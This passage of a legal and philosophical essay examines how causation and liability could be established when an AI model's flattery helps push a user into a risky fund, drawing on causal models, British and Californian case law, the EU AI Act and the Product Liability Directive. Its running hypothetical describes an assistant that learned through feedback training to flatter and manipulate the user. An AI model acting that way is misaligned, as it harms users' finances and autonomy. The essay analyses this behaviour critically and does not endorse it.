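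Human decisions raise another difficulty, because no set of pushes guarantees that a person will buy a fund. She may lose her nerve or be interrupted. Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and puts everything unmodelled into the background, so "two pushes are enough" becomes a claim about Ana on that day. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead defines causation for models in which the causes of a variable do not fix its value. There is no agreed definition yet, and according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), some authors argue for accepting several rather than seeking one.

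### Two counterfactual alternatives

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, developed a definition that repairs the but-for test. Their first versions let the user set other variables to values they did not actually have. Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses it to explain the outputs of neural networks. Under this version, the cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Changing the cause while holding some group of other variables (possibly empty) at their actual values must change the outcome. The cause must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

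In Pamela's case, we remove the shot while holding fixed that the poison did not take effect. She lives, so the shot is a cause. If we remove the poison instead, she still dies from the shot.

In the savings case, removing one push leaves two, which are still enough, so no single push is a cause by itself. But removing both the reply and the friend's advice leaves only the feed, and Ana keeps her savings where they are. The pair is therefore a minimal cause. Halpern suggests treating each member of such a pair as a cause, so the assistant counts as one.

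The NESS test looks for a group of influences that is sufficient for the outcome, while the Halpern-Pearl definition looks for a group whose removal undoes it. If the influences are independent and all push the same way, as they do here, both methods identify the same causes. Du and Chen (2026) prove a match of this kind in *Audita* for the models in their auditing system, which identifies the robots, AI agents or people that contributed to an accident.

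Beckers prefers a different combination of the two ideas, because the plain NESS test gives strange results when causes form chains. In one of his examples, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot is sufficient by itself, so the NESS test correctly identifies it as a cause, and the but-for test does not. But suppose the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor fires. The trainee's failure to shoot caused the supervisor's shot, which caused the death, so the plain NESS test counts the failure to shoot as a cause of the death.

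Something similar could happen to Ana. Suppose the feed is silent and she asks the online forum only if the assistant does not encourage her. The assistant replies neutrally, so she goes to the forum, and the forum and her friend persuade her to buy. Under the plain NESS test, the neutral reply was a cause of her buying the fund.

The counterfactual NESS definition (CNESS) adds a condition. The factor must have caused the outcome along some path of variables, and there must be an alternative value of the factor that would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any part of it. For the neutral reply, the path runs from the reply through the forum to the decision. The alternative is a flattering reply, which would have caused the same decision directly. The direct path counts as part of the longer one because all its variables are also on the longer one. The neutral reply therefore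 fails the condition and is not a cause. In the original savings case, the flattering reply is still a cause, because a neutral reply would not have helped cause the purchase along any path.

This solution depends on fine details of the model. Suppose we add a variable for Ana's pleasure at the reply, so that flattery affects her decision only by pleasing her. Her pleasure is not on the path through the forum, so the flattering reply no longer works along part of that path, and the neutral reply becomes a cause again. We can avoid this by making her visit to the forum depend on her pleasure instead of on the reply, but it is uncomfortable that the neutral reply's status as a cause should depend on that choice.

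The Halpern-Pearl definition and CNESS disagree about whether followers are causes. In an example that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in killing someone. They all shoot at the same moment, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, only the leader is a cause, because nobody would have fired if he had not acted, whereas the victim would still have died if a follower had refused. A follower and the leader together do not count as a cause either, because the pair is not minimal when the leader alone is enough. Under CNESS, every member of the gang is a cause, since each shot was sufficient for the death.

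Suppose one recommendation is enough to make Ana buy, and her feed automatically repeats whatever the assistant recommends. By the Halpern-Pearl definition, the assistant caused her decision and the feed did not, even though both urged her to buy. CNESS seems better here, because a company should not be able to stop its product from counting as a cause by making it copy another company's.

### Can a tiny push be a full cause?

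In the examples so far, every influence had the same strength. Suppose instead that the influence of Ana's friend has a strength of 6, her feed 3, an advert 3 and the assistant only 1. She moves her savings if the total is at least 10, and the actual total is 13. The friend, the feed and the assistant together reach exactly 10, so they are sufficient, but without the assistant they reach only 9. The assistant is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause under the NESS test, just as the friend is.

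| Influence | Strength | Total without it | But-for cause? | NESS cause? | Degree of responsibility | Share of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 6 | 7 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 46% |
| Feed | 3 | 10 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 23% |
| Advert | 3 | 10 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 23% |
| Assistant | 1 | 12 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 8% |

On Wright's account, the assistant's push can be a cause even if it was very small. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes, he imagines a flood to which a million people have each added a teaspoon of water. If no teaspoonful contributed to the destruction, he argues, the destruction becomes an uncaused miracle. He accepts that someone who adds a trivial amount to other people's much larger contributions should not be liable, but he treats this as a question of responsibility, not causation.

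The court did not accept that causation is purely factual. In its view, whether one of very many events is a cause depends on why we are asking, and in an insurance case it depends on what the insurer agreed to cover. The Restatement is closer to Wright. Under section 36, a trivial contribution to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm can be a factual cause, but the harm falls outside the scope of the person's liability. Separating causation from scope of liability works better for Ana's case, for the same reason that it helps to keep the company's fault out of the but-for test. A finding that the assistant contributed something is useful to a regulator even if the contribution was too small for a lawsuit. Courts can also exclude negligible contributions as a matter of causation.

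Wright's defence does not remove all the arbitrariness. If Ana needed a total of only 9, the friend and the feed would be enough without the assistant. Every other sufficient set that included the assistant would also be enough without it, so the assistant would not be a cause. But if we describe the feed as three separate stories, each with a strength of 1, then the friend, two of the stories and the assistant make exactly 9. The assistant is then a cause again, even though nothing about Ana or the assistant has changed.

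Halpern finds the same problem in an example of Wright's about two polluters. One discharges 15 units of waste and the other 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first polluter could only have discharged all 15 units or none, the second is not a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second is a cause. Halpern advises looking at what the first polluter could actually have done. For the feed, the question is whether it could have shown only some of the stories, which it presumably could.

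A more general way to handle trivial causes is to measure how responsible each one is for the outcome. Hana Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch before each of the other six became decisive, so N is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

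Ana's decision already depends on the friend, so the friend's degree is 1. The assistant becomes decisive if we silence the feed, which is one change, so its degree is 1/2. The feed and the advert also have degree 1/2, though each pushed three times as hard as the assistant. The degrees add up to 2.5, so they cannot be shares. Du and Chen make the same point about the degrees their auditing system reports. A court that ordered the assistant's company to pay half of Ana's losses because its degree was 1/2 would be misreading the number.

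Halpern admits that the definition is naive. In one of his examples, a voter with a single vote has a degree of 1/2 alongside a voter who controls 1,000 votes and can split them. He considers giving each variable a weight, or counting how many different changes would make a factor decisive. Counting does not help much in the assistant's case. For each influence, there are eight combinations of the other three being present or absent. The assistant, the feed and the advert are each decisive in two, and the friend is decisive in four. When only the threshold matters, a push of 1 can fill a gap of 1 as well as a push of 3 can. Weights would distinguish the two pushes, but would require measuring how hard each influence pushed.

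### What the assistant would have to believe

None of these definitions of causation depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given the situations it considers possible. In the original savings case, suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that two other influences are also pushing a user, a 30% chance that one is, and a 20% chance that none are. The assistant's degree of responsibility would be 1/2, 1 and 0 respectively, so the degree of blame is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55. We can calculate blame from the beliefs the company actually had, or from those it would have had if it had tested its product properly.

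Beckers's account of moral responsibility is meant to apply to the AI system itself. To be responsible for an outcome, the system must have had control over its action, the action must have caused the outcome in the CNESS sense, and the system must have believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. On Beckers's minimal view of control, a system controls whatever it does when its program runs correctly. Porter and colleagues would presumably reject this view, because they think an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise.

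Beckers's epistemic condition uses the system's own beliefs to compare its action with the alternatives. A system meets the condition if, by its own estimate, another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left the outcome equally likely but made the system less likely to cause it. The second case covers an assassin who is certain that his partner will shoot. His own shot does not make the death any more likely, but he could have avoided causing it. Similarly, if Ana had told the assistant that her friend and her feed had already convinced her, the fact that she would have bought the fund anyway would not excuse the assistant's flattery.

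Beckers gives the probability of the outcome priority over the probability of causing it. This order matters if refusing to discuss the fund would send Ana to the forum, where she would be more likely to buy. In that case, the assistant should stay in the conversation and explain the risks, even though it might become one of the causes of her decision.

This account suits unintended manipulation unusually well because it doesn't require the assistant to have intended that Ana buy the fund. Beckers leaves intention to future work on blame and praise. But the account does require the system to have probabilities for what Ana would do after each possible reply, and it is not obvious that a chatbot trained on user ratings has any. An investigator could ask a saved copy of the model how likely Ana was to buy after a flattering reply and after a neutral one. The answers would show what the model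 can predict when asked, but not that it used any such prediction when it wrote the reply. A system trained to please users could flatter Ana without representing her savings. Its reply would still be a cause, but the system would fail the epistemic condition. In that case the condition is better applied to the company, which could have estimated before releasing the assistant how users with savings respond to flattery.

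## The material-contribution test: a more than negligible part

The results of the but-for and NESS tests depend on how much it would have taken to make Ana move her savings, and often nobody knows. Under the material-contribution test, she would only have to prove that the assistant's reply made a more than negligible contribution to her decision or to the process that led to it. British courts developed the test in cases about disease, where doctors may know that something contributed to an illness but not whether the patient would have become ill without it.

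### One disease, two sources of dust

Mr Wardlaw worked for eight years in a foundry in Leith, where he breathed in silica dust and contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease. The dust came mainly from pneumatic hammers and swing grinders. His employers were not at fault for the dust from the hammers, because nobody knew how to stop it escaping, but they were at fault for the dust from the grinders, because they had let the extraction system clog up.

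The Scottish courts required the employers to prove that the grinders had not caused the disease. In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, put the burden back on Mr Wardlaw, who had to show that the employers' breach "caused or materially contributed to his injury", but he still won. A dissenting judge in Scotland had looked for the most probable source of the disease and chosen the hammers. Lord Reid thought this was a mistake, because the disease came from all the dust together. It was enough that the grinders had added a non-negligible amount.

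Sixty years later, in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Privy Council described the grinder dust as a partial cause of the whole disease rather than the cause of part of it. Ana could similarly argue that if the assistant, the friend and the feed all influenced her together, there is no point in picking out the one that most probably made her buy.

### Contributions to a process

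In *Bailey v The Ministry of Defence and Another* (2008), a hospital's negligent care after a gallstone procedure left a woman weak. She also developed pancreatitis, which was nobody's fault and weakened her further. About two weeks after the procedure, she vomited in her sleep and inhaled the vomit because she was too weak to respond naturally. Her heart stopped and she suffered brain damage. The trial judge could not say which cause had weakened her more, but found that each had contributed materially. The Court of Appeal upheld her claim. It said that a claimant can succeed if medical science can establish that the negligence made a more than negligible contribution to the injury, even if it cannot establish that the injury would probably not have happened without the negligence.

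Mr Williams went to a hospital in Bermuda with appendicitis. The staff took too long to scan him, and his operation began at least two hours and 20 minutes late. By then his appendix had ruptured, and sepsis had been developing for about six hours, injuring his heart and lungs. The trial judge thought that prompt treatment might have prevented these complications, but not that it probably would have, and awarded him only $2,000 for the extra hours of suffering. An appeal raised the award to $60,000. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, agreed that he should win, because the sepsis was a single continuous process and the delay had prolonged it, contributing materially to the injury.

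The hospital's barrister had argued that the test applied only to causes that operate at the same time, like the two kinds of dust. The Privy Council disagreed, although it accepted that an event can come too late to contribute. Ana's friend may have started recommending the fund weeks before Ana asked the assistant. On that reasoning, the assistant could still have contributed if Ana was undecided when she asked, but not if she had already made up her mind.

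Until 2023 it was unclear whether the test covered every kind of injury. Lawyers call an injury divisible if its severity depends on the amount of exposure, as with hearing loss caused by noise. Mills & Reeve's *A material difference in material contribution claims* (2024) gives mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as an example of an indivisible injury, because more exposure makes it more likely but not more severe. Lawyers now regard pneumoconiosis as divisible, and some judges had therefore confined the test to divisible injuries.

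In Holmes v Poeton Holdings, the Court of Appeal rejected that limit and held that the test applies to indivisible injuries. Mr Holmes had developed Parkinson's disease after working with an industrial solvent. He still lost, because the evidence did not show that the solvent can cause Parkinson's, let alone that it had caused his. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) emphasises that a claimant has to prove general causation first. The ruling helps Ana, since her decision to move a given sum is indivisible, but she would still need evidence that flattering assistants can push people into such decisions.

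A later Court of Appeal case, *Misa Zgonec-Rozej & Ors v Dr Stephen Pereira* (2025), limits the test in a way that works against her. A barrister took his own life while he was a voluntary patient at a psychiatric hospital. The trial judge found that his psychiatrist had breached his duty in three ways, but that it was not probable that any of them had made a difference. The family argued that the breaches had still contributed materially. The court replied that the material-contribution test does not arise when the evidence is good enough to answer the but-for question, whichever side the answer favours. It did not give the fact that the final act was the patient's own as a reason for rejecting the argument, so the test may be available for harm that people do to themselves under someone else's influence.

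In the savings case, we have assumed that any two of the three pushes would have been enough. The but-for question therefore has a definite answer that favours the company, and an English court that followed the 2025 ruling would stop there. Holmes left open how the test applies to overdetermined harm. As English law stands, the test is most useful to Ana if the evidence does not show whether the friend and the feed would have been enough on their own.

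### Contribution to harm and contribution to risk

The House of Lords' *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) concerned a premature baby who went blind after a hospital gave him too much oxygen. Excess oxygen can cause this kind of blindness, but so can at least four other conditions that affect premature babies. The claim failed. The grinder dust was certainly part of what made Mr Wardlaw ill, but the oxygen might have done nothing to this baby, and the hospital had only added one more possible cause. The Lawyers Service Newsletter's *Material contribution* (2025) therefore advises lawyers to check whether the causes worked together or each could have produced the injury on its own.

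Courts have sometimes accepted a contribution to the risk of harm instead of a contribution to the harm itself. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a man who worked in hot, dusty brick kilns developed dermatitis. His employers had provided no showers, so he cycled home caked in dust. Doctors could say that washing would have reduced the risk, but not that it would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords ruled in his favour. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with mesothelioma had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and no one could establish scientifically whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held each negligent employer liable for having materially increased the risk.

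British judges treat *Fairchild* as an exception because someone can increase a risk without causing any harm. If increasing a risk were always enough for liability, the hospital in *Wilsher* would have had to pay for blindness that its oxygen may not have caused. In *Williams*, the Privy Council also warned against mechanically inferring causation from an increased risk, since "a doubled tiny risk will still be very small". California has its own exception for asbestos-related cancers. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, it is enough that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the risk of developing cancer.

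An experiment in which flattering assistants lead more users to buy risky funds shows that flattery increases the risk of such purchases. To prove that the reply contributed to her own decision, Ana would need evidence that it played some part, such as her having quoted it to her husband or asked the assistant follow-up questions about how to make the transfer. If she skimmed the reply and forgot it, her case is like Wilsher, however strong the experiments are.

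### The substantial-factor standard in the United States

American judges often give juries a similar standard in different words. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would regard as having contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Jurors applied the substantial-factor standard in a 2026 verdict against social media companies.

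The instruction ends with an optional sentence, under which conduct is not a substantial factor "if the same harm would have occurred without that conduct". This sentence adds the but-for test to the standard. According to the accompanying notes, leaving the sentence out can be an error. In one case, General Motors argued that a crash was so violent that it would have broken the driver's ankles even without a defect in the car. The California Supreme Court held that the trial court should have instructed the jury on that argument.

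But judges should omit the sentence when several independent causes were each sufficient for the harm. In Major v. R.J. Reynolds (2017), a case about the carcinogens in cigarettes, a California appeal court extended this exception to cases with more than two causes in which "partial combinations" of them are sufficient. Ana's decision fits that description, so a Californian judge who followed Major would leave the sentence out, and the jury could find that the assistant was a substantial factor. An English judge could reject the same claim because Ana would have bought the fund anyway.

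The California Supreme Court has complained that defendants whose conduct was plainly a but-for cause use the word "substantial" to argue that their part was too small to count. It has said that even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it causes harm. The Petrie-Flom Center describes another confusion, which Sebok has documented. Courts used "substantial factor" both to explain why a railway was liable when its fire merged with another and to decide whether exposure to a toxic product had made someone ill. We know that the railway's fire was sufficient to cause the harm, but we may not know whether the product had any effect.

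The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its third Restatement. According to the law firm Clausen Miller's *Change of Course*, the institute found that the test had confused people and been misused, and that "substantial" could wrongly suggest a stricter standard than but-for. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) followed the institute and abandoned the phrase as "unnecessarily confusing", even for cases with several sufficient causes. According to Creedon and Gazda's *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor* (2021), the court made an exception for toxic exposure. The reasons for that exception might also apply to long exposure to a chatbot, if it is like exposure to a toxin.

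### Does influence build up like a dose?

Suppose Ana talks to the assistant about the fund 40 times over three months. Each time it agrees with her a little too readily, and she becomes slightly more confident. She decides to buy on 1 June, the day the fund opens to new investors. No single conversation was decisive, just as no single particle of dust gave Mr Wardlaw his disease. The material-contribution test does not require anyone to identify a decisive conversation.

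Suppose that by 1 June the friend has added 30 points to Ana's confidence, the feed 20, and the assistant 40, one for each conversation. She has 90 points and needs 70 to buy. No single conversation is a but-for cause, because without it she would still have 89. But the 40 conversations together are, because without them she would have only 50. Ana can therefore satisfy the but-for test by treating the company's conduct as a whole, even though each push was small.

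The material-contribution test becomes useful when nobody knows how many points she needed. Suppose the evidence suggests only that the number was between 20 and 70, with every value equally likely. She would have needed the assistant's points only if the number was above 50, which has a 40% probability. Her claim fails the but-for test, because she has to show that causation is more likely than not. She can succeed under the material-contribution test, because the assistant supplied 40 of the 90 points. Mr Williams was in much the same position, since his complications might have been avoided but nobody could say that they probably would have been.

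The strongest argument for the test is that someone who contributes to a harm should not escape responsibility merely because it is hard to know what a person would otherwise have decided. The company is also partly responsible for the uncertainty about what Ana would have done, since it kept up the influence for three months.

The comparison with a disease is imperfect, though. More silica dust can make pneumoconiosis worse, so a doctor can say that a patient's lungs are worse than they would have been with less dust, but Ana either buys the fund or does not. In the original savings case, with three equal pushes, the assistant contributed a third of the pressure on her, but her decision cannot be divided into thirds. We therefore cannot work out the assistant's part from the result. This does not rule the test out, since Holmes extended it to indivisible injuries.

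Dust also stays in the lungs, whereas the effect of a conversation may fade by the next morning. A tenth compliment may add less than the first, or put Ana off. A warning from her sister might cancel a week of encouragement. Chat logs would not show how much the flattery in them affected her. Adding up points assumes that influence accumulates as dust does, and someone would have to test that. The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues do not settle it, because they measured how a chat affected the decisions that followed, not the effect of months of use.

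The foundry also had both innocent and guilty dust, and an assistant's replies may be mixed in a similar way. Some may have explained the fund's fees correctly, while others praised Ana's judgement. If the complaint is about manipulation, only the flattery counts as the company's contribution, as only the grinder dust did in Mr Wardlaw's case. Explanation and flattery are harder to separate than the output of two machines, because one reply can contain both.

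The comparison therefore works best when the logs show a gradual change that follows the flattery. If Ana first asked whether the fund was safe, then how much to invest, and finally how to silence her doubts, we have some evidence of a continuous process like Mr Williams's sepsis. The comparison works badly for a single reply to someone who was already keen.

### Does "material" measure anything?

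Lord Reid said only that what counts as material "must be a question of degree". The California Supreme Court has said that courts have never defined "substantial factor" precisely, and that doing so is neither possible nor desirable. A critic could say that the test therefore leaves the result to the judge's or jury's instincts, especially when the contribution is influence, which has no natural unit.

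Supporters can answer that the test does not require measuring the contribution. The judge in Bailey could not say whether the poor care had weakened the patient more or less than the pancreatitis had, but he only had to find that the poor care's contribution was more than negligible. That works when a contribution is clearly large or clearly tiny. But a company with millions of users will face many borderline claims, and two juries could decide the same facts differently. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum effect in advance, such as a given change in users' choices in a controlled trial, although an average effect would not show how much a reply influenced Ana.

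Others object that the material-contribution test is the same as the but-for test. A contributor to a legal discussion group argued in a post in the *ODG archive* that if both kinds of dust contributed to Mr Wardlaw's disease, it would not have occurred had either been absent. The Privy Council took a similar view of Bailey. It reasoned that if the patient's total weakness caused her injury, the but-for test was satisfied, and the pancreatitis merely made her more vulnerable, like a person with an unusually thin skull. The Court of Appeal in Holmes rejected this reading as likely to cause confusion and treated the material-contribution test as an exception to the but-for test.

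The discussion-group argument is hasty, because a contribution to a total is necessary only if the rest would not have been enough. In *McGhee*, the House of Lords noted that the grinder dust had not been enough by itself to cause Mr Wardlaw's disease. That leaves open whether the hammer dust would have been enough by itself. If so, the grinder dust was not a but-for cause, even though it helped to damage his lungs.

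An example from Holmes shows that the material-contribution test could also be stricter than the but-for test. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025) quotes the judge's simplified model, in which a patient has 100 units of a certain kind of brain cell and develops Parkinson's because 70 of them die. If a solvent killed 35, the judge thought a court could easily find a material contribution. If it killed only one, he was not so sure. But if 70 is the minimum for the disease and exactly 70 died, that one unit was a but-for cause, because 69 would not have been enough, yet it might not count as a material contribution. The American Law Institute feared that the word "substantial" could have the same effect.

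*A Source of Material Confusion* objects that the number of units is irrelevant if nobody can identify which of them triggered the disease. This seems wrong if the disease depends only on the total, because the seventieth unit is then no more of a trigger than the first. Likewise, Ana's last conversation with the assistant need not matter more than the others. The objection is stronger for a disease that a single event sets off, because most of the exposure may have played no part. A decision could also work that way, since Ana might have ignored 39 conversations and acted on one remark.

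The test also differs from NESS with a minimum size. In the earlier example with four influences of unequal strength, the assistant's was the weakest. It was a NESS cause when Ana needed a total of 10, but not when she needed 9. Its share of the pressure was 8% in both cases, so if 8% is material, the assistant contributed in both. This is useful in practice because the verdict is less sensitive to a threshold that nobody can observe. The disadvantage is that when Ana needed 9, the assistant's push was not necessary to any set of influences sufficient to move her, so calling it a cause means accepting that taking part in a process is enough.

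The material-contribution test is probably the best choice when the threshold is unknown. If we know the threshold, the NESS test identifies redundant causes more precisely, and we don't have to decide what is material.

### Paying for a share or for the whole

When a harm is divisible, English courts try to make each defendant pay only for the part it caused. In the earlier example where the assistant led Ana to move an extra £2,000, the company would pay only for the losses on that sum. But the evidence may be too poor to divide the harm even in this way. Valentine, in *Material contribution*, defends a judge who refused to apportion damages because the harm was "functionally" indivisible.

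A defendant who contributed materially to an indivisible harm is liable for all of it. *Environment Agency v Ellis* (2008) compares this with a car crash caused by two negligent drivers. An injured passenger can claim her full loss from either driver, which protects her if the other has no money or has disappeared. The driver who pays can usually recover something from the other. California takes a similar position on responsibility. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because someone else was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

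Full liability seems harsher in Ana's case because her friend did nothing wrong, so the company could not recover anything from him. If she lost £6,000 and the assistant supplied 8% of the pressure, the company would still owe her the full amount. *A Source of Material Confusion* objects that Holmes turned full liability from an exception into the default, even where science cannot establish how much the defendant contributed.

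Dividing liability by share of the pressure would be gentler on the company, which would owe £2,000 if the three pushes were equal. Courts have divided liability in comparable ways, for example by market share when nobody could tell which company had made a harmful drug. But £2,000 would not be the loss that the assistant caused. If Ana would have bought the fund without the assistant, it added nothing to her loss, and if she would not have, the whole loss depended on it. Dividing the loss by share of the pressure can be a fair way to assign liability among those who took part, but it does not measure causation. It would also require estimating the relative strength of each push, which the material-contribution test was supposed to make unnecessary.

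Courts can also reduce damages for the claimant's own part in the harm. In the case of the barrister's death, the trial judge said that if the psychiatrist had been liable, he would have cut the award by 25% to reflect the patient's remaining autonomy. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether that was right. A court might similarly reduce Ana's damages because she was free to ignore the assistant, but the more its flattery impaired her judgement, the weaker the case for doing so.

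## Rules that ask for a likely effect or presume the cause

The but-for, NESS and material-contribution tests all require Ana to prove something about what led her to buy the fund. She may have little evidence of that, whereas the company has logs of her conversation and many others, and can test how users respond to different replies. It is arguably unfair, then, to make the victim prove what caused a particular choice. European Union (EU) law partly eases this burden. Its ban on manipulative AI can apply when a harmful effect is merely likely, and its new product liability law sometimes requires a court to presume a causal link unless the company disproves it.

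### A but-for question in a rule about likelihood

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the official wording, which sets four further conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
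- These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People thereby take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm only has to be likely, and an objective of distorting behaviour can be enough. But the wording about the decision sets a but-for test. Read literally, it excludes the savings case when all three influences are present, because Ana would have bought the fund anyway.

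The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads them less strictly. Its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* of February 2025 require "a plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The effects need not have fully materialised if scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life impact indicate that they are likely. The Commission takes this approach from consumer law, under which an authority has to prove only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. It does not have to show that the practice changed anyone's behaviour or that some percentage of consumers would have responded. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider a specific individual instead of an average consumer.

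The but-for question therefore still applies, but usually to a hypothetical person. An authority would ask whether flattery is likely to make an average user move savings that she would otherwise have left alone. Ana's friend and feed no longer matter much, unless most users have similar ones. If they do, the average user might buy the fund even without the flattery, and the problem of redundant causes returns.

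The baseline is also unclear. In discussing deceptive chatbots, the Commission refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI system or to the deceptive content. These two comparisons led to opposite results in the earlier example where Ana would have turned to an online forum.

The ban covers financial harm like Ana's if it is significant. It does not cover minor influence on behaviour, or harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. For example, a company may have no way of knowing that events in a user's private life will make him depressed.

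### Can manipulation be purposeful if nobody intended it?

The Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude them. It defines purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. A system may learn manipulation from its training data, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or learn to game the human feedback used in training. Ana's assistant is close to the feedback example.

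On this reading, the purpose can belong to the system, much as the aim in Klenk's indifference criterion need not be a mental state. The AI Act's definition of an AI system gives this reading some support because it allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed.

The Act's own explanation of the ban, which the European Commission reproduces in *Recital 29*, is less clear. It says that a provider need not intend to cause significant harm, but also that it may not be possible to assume "an intention to distort behaviour" if the distortion comes from unforeseeable outside factors. The second statement would have little point if an intention to distort never mattered. A company could therefore argue that the ban applies only if it intended to distort behaviour, even if it need not have intended the harm. It could add that the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because fines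 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Guidelines are also not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*.

The Commission's reading still seems better. If every case required an intention to distort behaviour, the words "or the effect" would add very little to "the objective".

The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental". It does not treat such behaviour as purposeful, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Ana's company might say that the effect on her savings was incidental, because training rewarded agreement on every subject, not purchases of risky funds. But the exception concerns the behaviour, and the flattery was not incidental, because training selected it. The company would have a better case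 if the assistant had happened to flatter one user in a way that nothing in its training favoured.

Precautions matter again when an authority assesses the causal link between the manipulation and the harm. The Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. This mixes causation with fault, since careful testing is irrelevant to whether the flattery led Ana to buy.

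Nobody seems to have tested these questions in practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have had the power to enforce the bans since August 2025 but had announced no enforcement by early 2026. The first enforcement test, reported in Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still refers companies to the 2025 Guidelines.

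The EU added to the list of bans in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which prohibits AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban should be much easier to apply than the ban on manipulation, because it doesn't require working out what anyone would otherwise have decided.

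### How the new Product Liability Directive presumes a cause

A fine under the AI Act would not compensate Ana. She might seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not at fault. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".) Member states have to write it into national law, and not all are ready. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

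The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to make the company disclose what it has. In some circumstances the court must then presume part of her case:

| The court presumes | if |
|---|---|
| a defect | the company fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| a defect | the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage |
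| a defect | an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| a causal link | the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect |
| a defect, a causal link or both | proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and it also has separate defences. For instance, it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the company had it. The maker of Ana's assistant would find this hard to prove, because by 2024 researchers had published work on how training on user feedback can produce manipulation.

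In the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the recitals, which explain its purpose, give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make the causal link harder to prove. According to the recitals, national law often requires a high degree of probability, which could leave people unable to use their right to compensation.

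The idea has some precedent. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2017 judgment, Sanofi Pasteur, in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to rely on "serious, specific and consistent presumptions" in vaccine cases, even without a scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the illness.

Ana's more basic problem is that the Directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as her lost savings. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent makes. The Directive would not shift such losses to the seller.

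Personal injury includes psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. The recitals add that the harm must be medically certified, affect the person's general state of health and potentially require therapy or medical treatment. Regret or a few sleepless nights would not qualify. If Ana developed depression after losing her savings, she could claim for therapy and lost wages, because those losses result from the illness. She still could not claim the savings, because she lost them before she became ill. She would have to rely on national law and its ordinary burden of proof to recover them.

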